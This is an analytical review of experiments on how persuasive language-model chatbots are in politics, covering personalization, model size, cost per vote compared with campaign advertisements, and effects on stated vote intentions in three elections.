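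Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe. Or post-training may have led it to represent each group by its most common opinion, so that a message written for a Democrat addresses a stereotype and puts off actual Democrats.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone ads, objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept the first point. The share of readers who said the text would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves was only 4.3 percentage points higher for tailored messages than for untailored ones. They reject the second point because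 party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and are the kind of data campaigns have. This is a good answer to the fear that campaigns will feed voter databases into a language model, but it is less reassuring about a company whose chatbot already has detailed information about its users.

### One generic message against three alternatives

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both personalization and conversation in two preregistered US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' personal views in the classroom with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against the participant's initial position through a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy that helps people find their own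 reasons to change.

The effects did not increase in that order, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation over one generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 pp, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. They also found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, but that one-sentence summaries of their core arguments overlapped heavily. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether it helps to adapt how the model presents an argument. It is weaker evidence on whether a model could persuade people by finding a different argument for each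 person, which Salvi and colleagues suspect GPT-4 did in the debates.

Conversation showed no benefit in the American research, whereas it clearly beat a fixed message in the large UK experiments. The results may differ because the American treatments took a few minutes at most, the British conversations were longer, and the models and instructions were different. The American researchers chose short conversations deliberately and warn that longer ones might give other results.

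### A gain of 0.43 percentage points

The UK experiments were large enough to find a much smaller benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing a conversation. The simplest added the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second trained models further on earlier conversations, along with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts about them. The third used all these data to train a reward model that predicted how much each candidate reply would change an opinion, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score.

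Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The gain is probably real but only about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 pp. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 pp over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much as personalization added.

By the sample-size formula given earlier, an experiment needs about 53,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 pp, or about 18,000 if it also asks for opinions beforehand. Hackenburg and Margetts had about 1,400 people in their untailored group. Their null result is compatible with the small positive one, since 0.43 lies within their interval of −3.6 to 0.8.

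### Squaring this with the debate experiment

The debate experiment appears to contradict these findings mainly because its main result compares GPT-4 with humans. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites that result as confirmation that personalization is "a decisive factor".

The relevant comparison, GPT-4 with and without the data, gave an odds ratio of about 1.49. Multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55 gives an approximate difference of 0.22 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 5.5 pp on the scale used for the other experiments, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 11 pp.

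| Experiment | Format | What the model knew | Gain from tailoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Six facts | About 5.5 pp (0.3 to 11), converted |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Single message | One to nine facts | −1.4 pp (−3.6 to 0.8) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single message | Traits and beliefs | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Opinion and reasons, in some versions also nine facts | 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |

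The debate study's interval barely includes a gain of 0.43 percentage points. If that were the true gain in the debates too, an estimate as high as 5.5 would be unlikely but not extraordinary, so imprecision could explain the whole discrepancy.

The difference between the settings may also have affected the results. GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument for the opponent may have mattered more than it does for a chatbot with nine minutes to go through all of them. We can't tell from the debate data whether this effect was real or luck. A larger experiment could test it by varying both the length of the replies and the access to personal data.

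*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar change in another team's work on political chatbots. In three experiments, the chatbot tailored all its replies to participants' stated political preferences, and an analysis afterwards identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the team added a group that got untailored replies and found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored groups.

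A lack of detailed personal data probably explains only part of why tailoring adds so little. In the UK experiments, the model had people's own explanations of their views, which bear more directly on the disagreement than age or gender, yet tailoring still added less than 1 pp. Participants can also tell an ordinary chatbot what they think during the conversation, which soon provides some of the information in a profile. That cannot explain the null results for single messages, where the reader has no chance to reply.

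The best explanation for those results may be that a good generic argument, like message C in the example, already works on most people. Argyle and colleagues found that people with different initial views sometimes moved by different amounts, but the ranking of the four treatments hardly depended on those views. Earlier work by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which Hackenburg and Margetts call the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting at the time, did find a significant advantage for tailoring on some issues. That team first tested messages on people and used the results to predict which would suit whom, instead of relying on a model's guesses about a group. However, the personalized reward model in the UK experiments also learned from people's measured responses, and its gain was no more than 1 pp.

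### Chatbots that remember their users

None of these experiments tested a chatbot with access to months of conversations with a person about their job, marriage and worries. Such a chatbot would have the rich psychological information that Teeny and Matz call for, without the person taking a personality test.

The closest experiment so far is *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. The chatbot had summaries of previous conversations for one group, a profile from a long survey for another, and neither for a third. After the first session, both personalized groups reported being less inclined to take the advice than the third group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The first group's chatbot had no previous conversations to draw on that day, so the researchers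 suspect that its instructions to personalize caused the difference. The gap narrowed over the week.

Personalization did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), but that analysis was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Five days is also a short history, and because the chatbot had no opinion to promote, the experiment cannot show whether memory would make a chatbot more persuasive.

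Two other studies from 2026 did not find that tailoring helped, but neither is strong evidence against it. Yazan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 argue against experts on a fictional flood-defence budget, sometimes with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. The neutral assistant, which used no such analogies, was the most persuasive. However, the estimates are noisy because the 407 participants were split across four versions, and the tailored assistant told participants it was using their background, which a covert persuader would avoid. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to parents about climate change and found no benefit from personalizing them, but the generic letter did not significantly outperform a factual text either, so there was little persuasive effect for tailoring to increase.

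By contrast, models in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, scored much higher when they had access to a client's full profile. But another model judged the dialogues, so the scores are predictions of persuasion, not measurements of how much people's opinions changed.

A proper test would recruit people who already have a long history with a chatbot, randomly assign whether a persuader can see that history, and measure their opinions before and after the persuasion attempt. Detecting a gain of 1 percentage point would take about 3,400 people per group, and all of them would have to agree to let researchers use their private conversations to try to persuade them.

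## The 24-model experiment on model size

Even if personalizing its messages makes a model only slightly more persuasive, making the model larger might help a lot. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and larger models do better at many tasks. If persuasiveness also increased with size, each new generation of larger models would change minds more easily than the last, and whoever had the largest models would have an advantage.

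Early evidence suggested that larger models were more persuasive. Anthropic described a "clear scaling trend across model generations" in its comparison of Claude models. But it compared only five models, and new generations tend to differ from old ones in training as well as size, so the trend could have come from either. On some other tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of model size much more directly in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They collected their data in April and May 2024, before the UK chatbot experiments.

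### Changing the size and little else

The team used 22 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the models or train them further. They came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon) and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Models in the same family mostly share a design and training data, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size.

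Differences in post-training could still have skewed the comparison, so the researchers started with models that had no post-training and trained them all on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They did not train any model to persuade. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they found no significant difference between a Llama 2 model trained this way and the version that its developer, Meta, had post-trained.

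The experiment also included two leading commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their developers keep the models' sizes secret, so for the main analysis the researchers deliberately guessed low, at 300 billion parameters each.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and foreign aid, for a total of 720 messages. The human benchmark was one message per issue that had changed opinions in an earlier experiment, a tougher standard than the untrained writers and debaters in the early studies.

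The 25,982 American participants each got one issue at random. Of these, 75% read a message by a model, 5% read the human message, and 20%, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about their issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The team did not ask for opinions beforehand, but adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge to make the estimates more precise.

### What a tenfold increase buys

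The models' messages had an average persuasive effect of 5.77 percentage points on an agreement scale (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). A 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections, as Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, remarks in a summary, but this effect is not a swing in votes.

Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers fitted a straight line to the effect against the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, as they had preregistered, and got a slope of 1.26 pp (0.65 to 1.87). For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the line gives

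difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

Only the ratio of the sizes matters in this formula. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 pp, whether the model starts with one billion parameters or a hundred billion. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × ln 10, or 2.9 pp, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.3. But each tenfold increase takes ten times as many extra parameters as the one before:

| Increase in size | Parameters added | Gain in persuasive effect | Gain per billion added |
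|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 3 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.9 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 3 to 30 billion | 27 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.11 pp |
| 30 to 300 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.011 pp |
| 300 to 3,000 billion (extrapolated) | 2,700 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.0011 pp |

Returns diminish in this sense, but they are not necessarily small. The researchers call the commercial models "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less, but 2.9 pp is half the average effect of a message and nearly seven times what personalization added in the UK conversations. If the line held, persuasion would rise steadily with each tenfold increase in model size.

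The average effect also probably understates how persuasive large models can be. The researchers treat 5.77 pp as the effect for a model with 37.9 billion parameters, the arithmetic mean of the 24 sizes. But a line fitted to the logarithm of model size is centred at the mean logarithm, which corresponds to about 6 billion parameters. If the team centred the line there, as its description of the method implies, the line predicts an effect of about 10.7 pp for a 300-billion-parameter model.

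The gain from size differed a lot between issues. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues, so a tenfold increase in model size might add 1 pp on one issue and 5 pp on another. Messages about affirmative action had fairly small effects and gained little from size, while messages about privatizing veterans' healthcare had much larger effects and gained more. The researchers note that the gains may be similar as a proportion of each issue's average effect.

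Individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of three messages is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here is also 2.9 pp. A campaign that picked the best of three messages would then gain as much as from using a model ten times larger. It would have to test the messages on people first, since professionals can hardly predict which ones work. The gain may be smaller for good models, because some of the variation probably comes from small models writing nonsense.

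### Small models that kept up

Comparisons between particular models support "barely" more strongly than the line does. Claude 3 Opus had the higher estimated persuasiveness of the two commercial models, but neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 13B also performed similarly, and no model significantly outperformed the human messages. The smallest Pythia model wrote incoherent or irrelevant text, which participants were much more likely to recognise as AI-written.

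The comparison with Qwen1.5-7B is less precise than one might expect from such a large experiment. The researchers split the AI group evenly between four size classes, and the smallest class contained 14 models, so each small model had about 350 readers, compared with 2,400 for each commercial one. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus has a standard error of at least 1.4 pp, and the experiment would usually fail to detect a real gap of 2 pp.

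Luck may also have helped Qwen1.5-7B. Among 14 small models, the ones that came closest to Claude 3 Opus probably include some that happened to write unusually good messages or get unusually receptive readers.

### Whether the curve flattens

A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so evidence of a ceiling would require the data to bend away from it. The researchers first checked for such a bend by adding squared and cubed terms to the line, and found none. They also compared the logarithmic curve with four others, in an analysis they had not preregistered. A log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, fit best.

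The choice of curve makes a big difference to forecasts. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. At 30 trillion, the gain would be perhaps 5 pp under a power law and 5.8 pp under the preregistered line.

The evidence for levelling off is fairly thin. The log-logistic curve has a better AIC, a standard measure of fit, than the logarithmic one by 9 points, a substantial margin. Its advantage is only 1.5 points on the BIC, which penalises complicated curves more heavily. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one.

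The top of the curve also depends on two models whose size nobody outside the companies knows. If they have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports claim, the evidence that persuasiveness levels off with size is stronger, because the extra parameters added so little persuasiveness. But the developers also did their own post-training on these two models. If that made them less persuasive, the curve would seem to level off even if size still helped.

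The researchers think it unlikely that the two commercial models were deliberately trained to be less persuasive. Both wrote every message they were asked for, and training a model to argue badly would probably damage its writing in general. That reasoning is sound, but post-training can also change persuasiveness unintentionally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two versions of one model, equal in size and released seven months apart, whose persuasiveness differed by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in training computation. With differences that large between models of the same size, two commercial models can't establish how persuasiveness changes with size.

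### Staying on topic

The researchers then tried to explain why larger models persuade better. They found that a crude score they called "task completion" significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. It gave each message one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing for the correct side. They also measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language, but none of these finer measures was a significant predictor.

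Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4's scores matched the final human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score all 730 messages, including the ten written by people. According to the fitted curve, models that averaged 2 points or less did not persuade, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models already had the maximum score. Once the researchers adjusted for the score, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer significant.

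Model size can matter even when its effect disappears after adjusting for whether messages are usable. Suppose a small model writes a usable message half the time and a large model always does, and each usable message moves readers 10 points while the others move nobody. The average effects are 5 and 10 points, so the large model is twice as persuasive because of its size. Among usable messages alone, both models average 10 points and the difference disappears. The adjustment shows that size helped by making more messages usable, and that an even larger model could gain nothing more in this way.

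That conclusion is tentative, because with only 24 models and a score that rises with size, the effects of size and score are hard to separate. A non-significant effect of size may still be real. The score is also coarse, since a dull school essay and a brilliant speech both get 3 points. If larger models also choose better arguments, the analysis may wrongly attribute the effect of those arguments to the score.

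The researchers also could not assign task-completion scores to models at random. A small model might score 3 because it had unusually good training data, which could also improve its arguments. Among models that score 3, the small ones would then have an advantage that makes up for their smaller size, and adjusting for the score would hide a real benefit of size. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences like this could explain the pattern and say that readers should treat the explanation as tentative.

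If the explanation is right, much larger future models are less of a worry, but small models are already a concern. Many people can run a model with 7 billion parameters themselves, and 10,000 ordinary training examples were enough to make one persuasive. A propagandist would not need access to a leading company's model or have to get around its safeguards.

### From "scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

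Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues first posted the results in June 2024 as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. In that version, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models and that there was an "imminent ceiling" on persuasion. The published version has the same participants and slope, but it calls task completion a "potential mediator" and says that further scaling "may not much increase" persuasion. It also adds the comparison of curves.

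The new title is better. "Law" was a strong word for a line fitted to 24 models with a wide interval around its slope. It also conflicted with the claim of a ceiling, because a logarithmic law doesn't have one. "Diminishing returns" describes both the logarithmic and log-logistic curves, and "single-message" specifies where the result applies.

### Newer models and longer formats

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design with newer models. The nearest check comes from the UK experiments, where some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply effects of about 7.2 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 probably took over five times as much computation to train. This is only weak evidence for a ceiling because the two results come from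 separate experiments.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3 models, GPT-4 models and Claude 3 models. Each group had only three to five studies, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Some newer work suggests that more capable models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 in conversations and attributed a substantial rise in persuasion to general gains in capability. However, capability depends on much more than size, and the seven models also differ in training, so the experiments can't show how persuasive a larger but otherwise identical model would be.

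A 200-word message may also be too short for a large model to use its full persuasive ability, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise. In their later UK conversations, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect.

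## Chatbots against campaign advertisements, and the cost per vote

Campaigns already spend money on changing minds, mostly through advertisements. A chatbot is only worth adding if it changes more minds for the same money, and an experiment that compares it with no persuasion at all can't settle that. Chen and colleagues at Yale compared chatbots with videos that argue for the same policies, in two experiments with 10,417 people, and then estimated what each method would cost per person persuaded. They posted the study in May 2025. The Journal of Experimental Political Science has since published it with almost the same figures, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

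### Two experiments with Claude

The first experiment, in December 2024, was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. One group watched a three-minute video of a teacher who had taught excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers picked this video because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. Two other groups had a text conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified itself as an AI to one group and posed as a human participant to the other. Drawing heavily on training materials from earlier experiments on persuasive conversations, the researchers instructed it to keep each reply under 60 words, ask what the person thought, name their emotions and rebut common objections. The typical participant wrote about 100 words and received about 260.

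The video moved the five-point index of immigration attitudes by 0.349 points and the chatbot moved it by 0.363, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.60). The two effects were still about equal five weeks later. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no measurable difference either.

Three minutes is much longer than a normal campaign advertisement, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot and the advertisements both argued for the lower college fees, for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, and against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The table shows how much the chatbot and the advertisements each increased the share of people who agreed with these positions, compared with people who watched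 an unrelated video.

| Issue | Chatbot | Advertisement | Length of advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| College fees | 20.3 points | 19.1 points | 43 seconds |
| Minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points | 30 seconds |
| Restrooms | 6.0 points | 9.8 points | 60 seconds |

Across the three issues, the advertisements outperformed the chatbots by 0.1 points on the share in favour, with an interval of about 2 points in either direction. On the full five-point answers, the advertisements' lead was about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was significant (P = 0.02) and came mostly from the restroom issue.

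The chatbot tied or narrowly lost, even though it had up to 500 seconds to persuade people. The human arguments came as professionally made video and Claude's came as text, so the experiment can't show whether Claude argues worse than people do, though that hardly matters to a campaign choosing between the videos and the chatbot.

### Newer models

In their 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues report that chatbots have overtaken advertisements in persuasiveness. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on two of the issues from the 2025 study. On college fees, the four models raised the share in favour by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models raised the share who agreed with them by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. The team took that estimate from the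 2025 study because a technical fault had left the advertisement's page blank in the new one. They reweighted the original 9.7-point effect to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9.

The researchers attribute the change to better models, but their numbers don't fit that explanation very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 20.3 points on college fees and 12.5 on the minimum wage, and the newer models did about the same while writing more than twice as many words. The advertisements' effects changed more than the chatbots' did. In the earlier experiment, the college-fees advertisement had gained 19.1 points. The reweighting is also puzzling, because it cut the minimum-wage effect by more than a third although the researchers describe the differences between the two samples as small.

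The college-fees result from August is still good evidence that chatbots can persuade people more than an advertisement, because the team randomly assigned people to one or the other in the same experiment. However, it covers only one advertisement on one issue. A further experiment in November 2025 included models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no advertisement for comparison.

### Receiving and accepting a message

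Campaigns have to pay to reach voters, a step that survey experiments skip. The Yale researchers draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that voters must receive a political message before they can accept or reject it. The participants in the experiments had agreed to take a survey for money, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to the video. They were almost certain to receive the message, so the experiments measured whether they accepted it.

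The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

people contacted × share who receive the message × share of those who change their mind

If 1% of the people a campaign contacts talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot changes the minds of 20% of those who do, it persuades 2 of every 1,000 people contacted. An advertisement that half of those contacted watch, and that changes the minds of 1% of viewers, persuades 5. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online persuasion in general, makes the related point that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

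People have to choose to talk to a political chatbot, whereas a non-skippable YouTube advertisement plays before the video they came to see. Chen and colleagues tested how many people would choose to chat. They first ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so. These reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot, fewer than 0.4% of the accounts reached.

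The researchers then ran an advertisement offering a $1 gift card. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 248 took the survey. In 59% of the conversations that followed, the person wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no arguments. The person wrote at least one statement in 102 conversations and at least two in 73. Those 73 are 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement.

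### How the team got $100 and $48 to $74

For either method,

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ probability that this changes the person's mind

The word "vote" is used loosely here, since nobody in the study cast a ballot. It means one more person who supports lower college fees for undocumented immigrants and would still say so about a month later.

For both methods, the team started from a lasting gain of 5 percentage points in the share of people in favour, measured five weeks after the first experiment. The paper's text gives this as the result for the college-fees question, but its tables show about 7 points. The text and tables also differ on the gain for that question immediately after the conversation (13 points in the text, 15.5 in the tables). Five is close to the average of the three immigration questions. Using 7 would reduce the cost per vote by the same proportion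 for both methods, so the comparison between them would not change.

Campaign practitioners told the researchers that a thousand views of a non-skippable YouTube advertisement cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. The team assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would survive outside the survey. That leaves 0.05 points, or 5 extra supporters per 10,000 views:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

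For the chatbot, they divided the cost of a conversation by the full 5 points, or 0.05. That cost includes about 5 cents for running the model.

| How people were recruited | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | | | $2.39 | $48 |

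The middle row counts every conversation in which the person wrote at least one statement. The typical participant in the experiments took four turns, so a conversation with only one statement probably has less than the full effect. Counting only the 73 longer conversations raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and about $73 per vote.

Nearly all of the cost is in recruiting people to talk to the chatbot, so a cheaper model would save a campaign almost nothing. Recruitment would cost much less if people already used the persuader's chatbot. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election.

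The researchers thought chatbots would be cheaper per vote but harder to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatbot conversations with all of them would win 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. The researchers also estimated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Per person reached, YouTube and Meta are nearly the same, with about one vote for every 2,000 people on YouTube and one for every 2,300 on Meta. The estimate of 57,000 votes is probably too high, as the team acknowledges, because people respond more readily to a university than to most other senders.

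### What happens with a different field discount

The 1% is a field discount, the factor researchers apply to an effect measured in a survey to estimate the effect in ordinary life. To choose it, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's 16-percentage-point effect in a survey would remain one day after someone saw the video as a non-skippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

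The team used the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns often have tiny effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This has some merit, since twelve people is a small panel and practitioners have a poor record of predicting which messages work. But the researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect, and almost everything in the published ranking follows from that difference in treatment.

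If a view costs 5 cents and has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in surveys, an advertisement's cost per vote is $1 divided by the fraction of that effect that survives. A vote costs $100 if 1% survives, and about $7 if 14% survives, the experts' median estimate. Advertisements cost less per vote than every chatbot route once a little over 2% of their survey effect survives.

| Advertisement keeps | Chatbot keeps | Cost per vote, advertisement | Cost per vote, chatbot |
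|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 (as published) |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 50% | $7 | $96 to $147 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

It isn't clear how much to discount the chatbot's effect. Advertisements are discounted partly because people look away while they play, but someone who types a reply is paying at least some attention. Keeping 14% of the effect, as for advertisements, is therefore probably too low for the chatbot. Keeping 100% is surely too high, since the researchers found that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came through Meta. The 50% in the table is a guess between the two.

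The price of advertising is just as uncertain. According to Google's data, a thousand views cost $2.70 to $8.10 instead of $50. At those prices, an advertisement costs $5 to $16 per vote even if it keeps only 1% of its effect, so the ranking reverses with the same discount.

Two smaller problems bias the estimated cost of advertisements in opposite directions. The experts' answers already allowed for a day of fading, but the team applied the discount to an effect that had been fading for five weeks. It therefore counted some of the fading twice, which makes advertisements look too expensive. The team also didn't follow up the people who watched real advertisements, so it took the lasting effect from the teacher's three-minute video. The effect of short advertisements may fade faster, which would make them look too cheap.

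These uncertainties matter less because a chatbot conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view of an advertisement. A chatbot therefore has to be at least 48 times as persuasive in ordinary life to cost less per vote. In the 2025 experiments, the two were about equally persuasive. In the follow-up, the chatbots' effect was 1.5 times the advertisement's on college fees and 2.3 times on the minimum wage. Even if the Yale team overestimated the effect of advertisements by a factor of 2.3, advertisements would cost about $16 per vote at the experts' median discount.

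Choosing 1% favoured the chatbots, but the researchers still concluded that chatbots were not a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. A more realistic discount strengthens that conclusion. The claim that chatbots are cheaper per vote, which Hedrih's article repeats in its opening sentence, depends on the 1% figure.

### What campaigns achieve outside surveys

Field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly selected voters, don't require guessing a discount. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 of them, including nine of their own. Joshua Kalla is also one of the Yale researchers, who cite this paper in support of their 1% figure.

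Across the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election increased the favoured candidate's share of the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. This effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the true effect may be zero, the cost per vote has no upper limit, and neither $7 nor $100 is a very informative estimate for candidates in a general election.

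Kalla and Broockman's own experiments are the most relevant to chatbots, because they tested conversation. They worked with Working America, whose canvassers asked people at their doors which issue mattered most to them, then discussed the candidates' records on it. The voters had certainly received the message, but close to election day nearly all of these experiments found no effect on which candidate they supported. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and otherwise choose by party label. A chatbot would face the same difficulty, however well it did in a survey.

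Campaign advertisements seem to have little effect even when people have to watch them. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. The average effect on the share who intended to vote for the favoured candidate was 0.7 percentage points and not significant. A later errata note corrects eight other numbers in the paper but doesn't change its conclusions. Participants had to watch these advertisements, much as they did at Yale, where the effects were 10 to 19 points. So much of the gap between the Yale results and election results must come from what people were asked about. Americans seem far more willing to change their answer on college fees than their candidate for president.

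Digital advertisements have produced similar results in real elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

Campaigns have larger effects when voters have no party label to rely on. In ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 percentage points (1.4 to 5.0). The Yale experiments also asked about policies, so ballot measures are a closer comparison than a presidential race. The 3.2-point effect is more than sixty times the 0.05 points that the Yale team assumed for an advertisement. About half of the ballot-measure results come from mail and the rest from phone calls and doorstep visits, which cost more than a YouTube view and may work better. Even so, a paper that finds effects this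 large on policy votes is weak support for a 1% discount.

A campaign can also find persuadable voters, although that takes work. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which groups its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, this gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

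## Experiments on votes, petitions and purchases

Most AI persuasion experiments measure only opinions, but a shift of a few points on an agreement scale matters little to a campaign if people still vote as they would have anyway. Three research teams have since measured how people say they will vote, whether they sign a petition, and which book they pick from an online shop. The petitions and books were real, but the votes were only stated intentions.

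### Chatbots in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. American participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump), rated how likely they were to vote, and said whom they would choose if the election were that day. They then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. A chatbot used these answers to argue for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, in a three-round conversation of about eight minutes. Participants then answered the same questions again.

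These three experiments had no neutral control group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of both. If the chatbots were equally persuasive, each one's effect is about half the gap. In the table, preference is in points on the 0 to 100 scale, and stated votes are shares of people.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (95% interval) | Gap in stated votes |
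|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Mark Carney 8.4 pp, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

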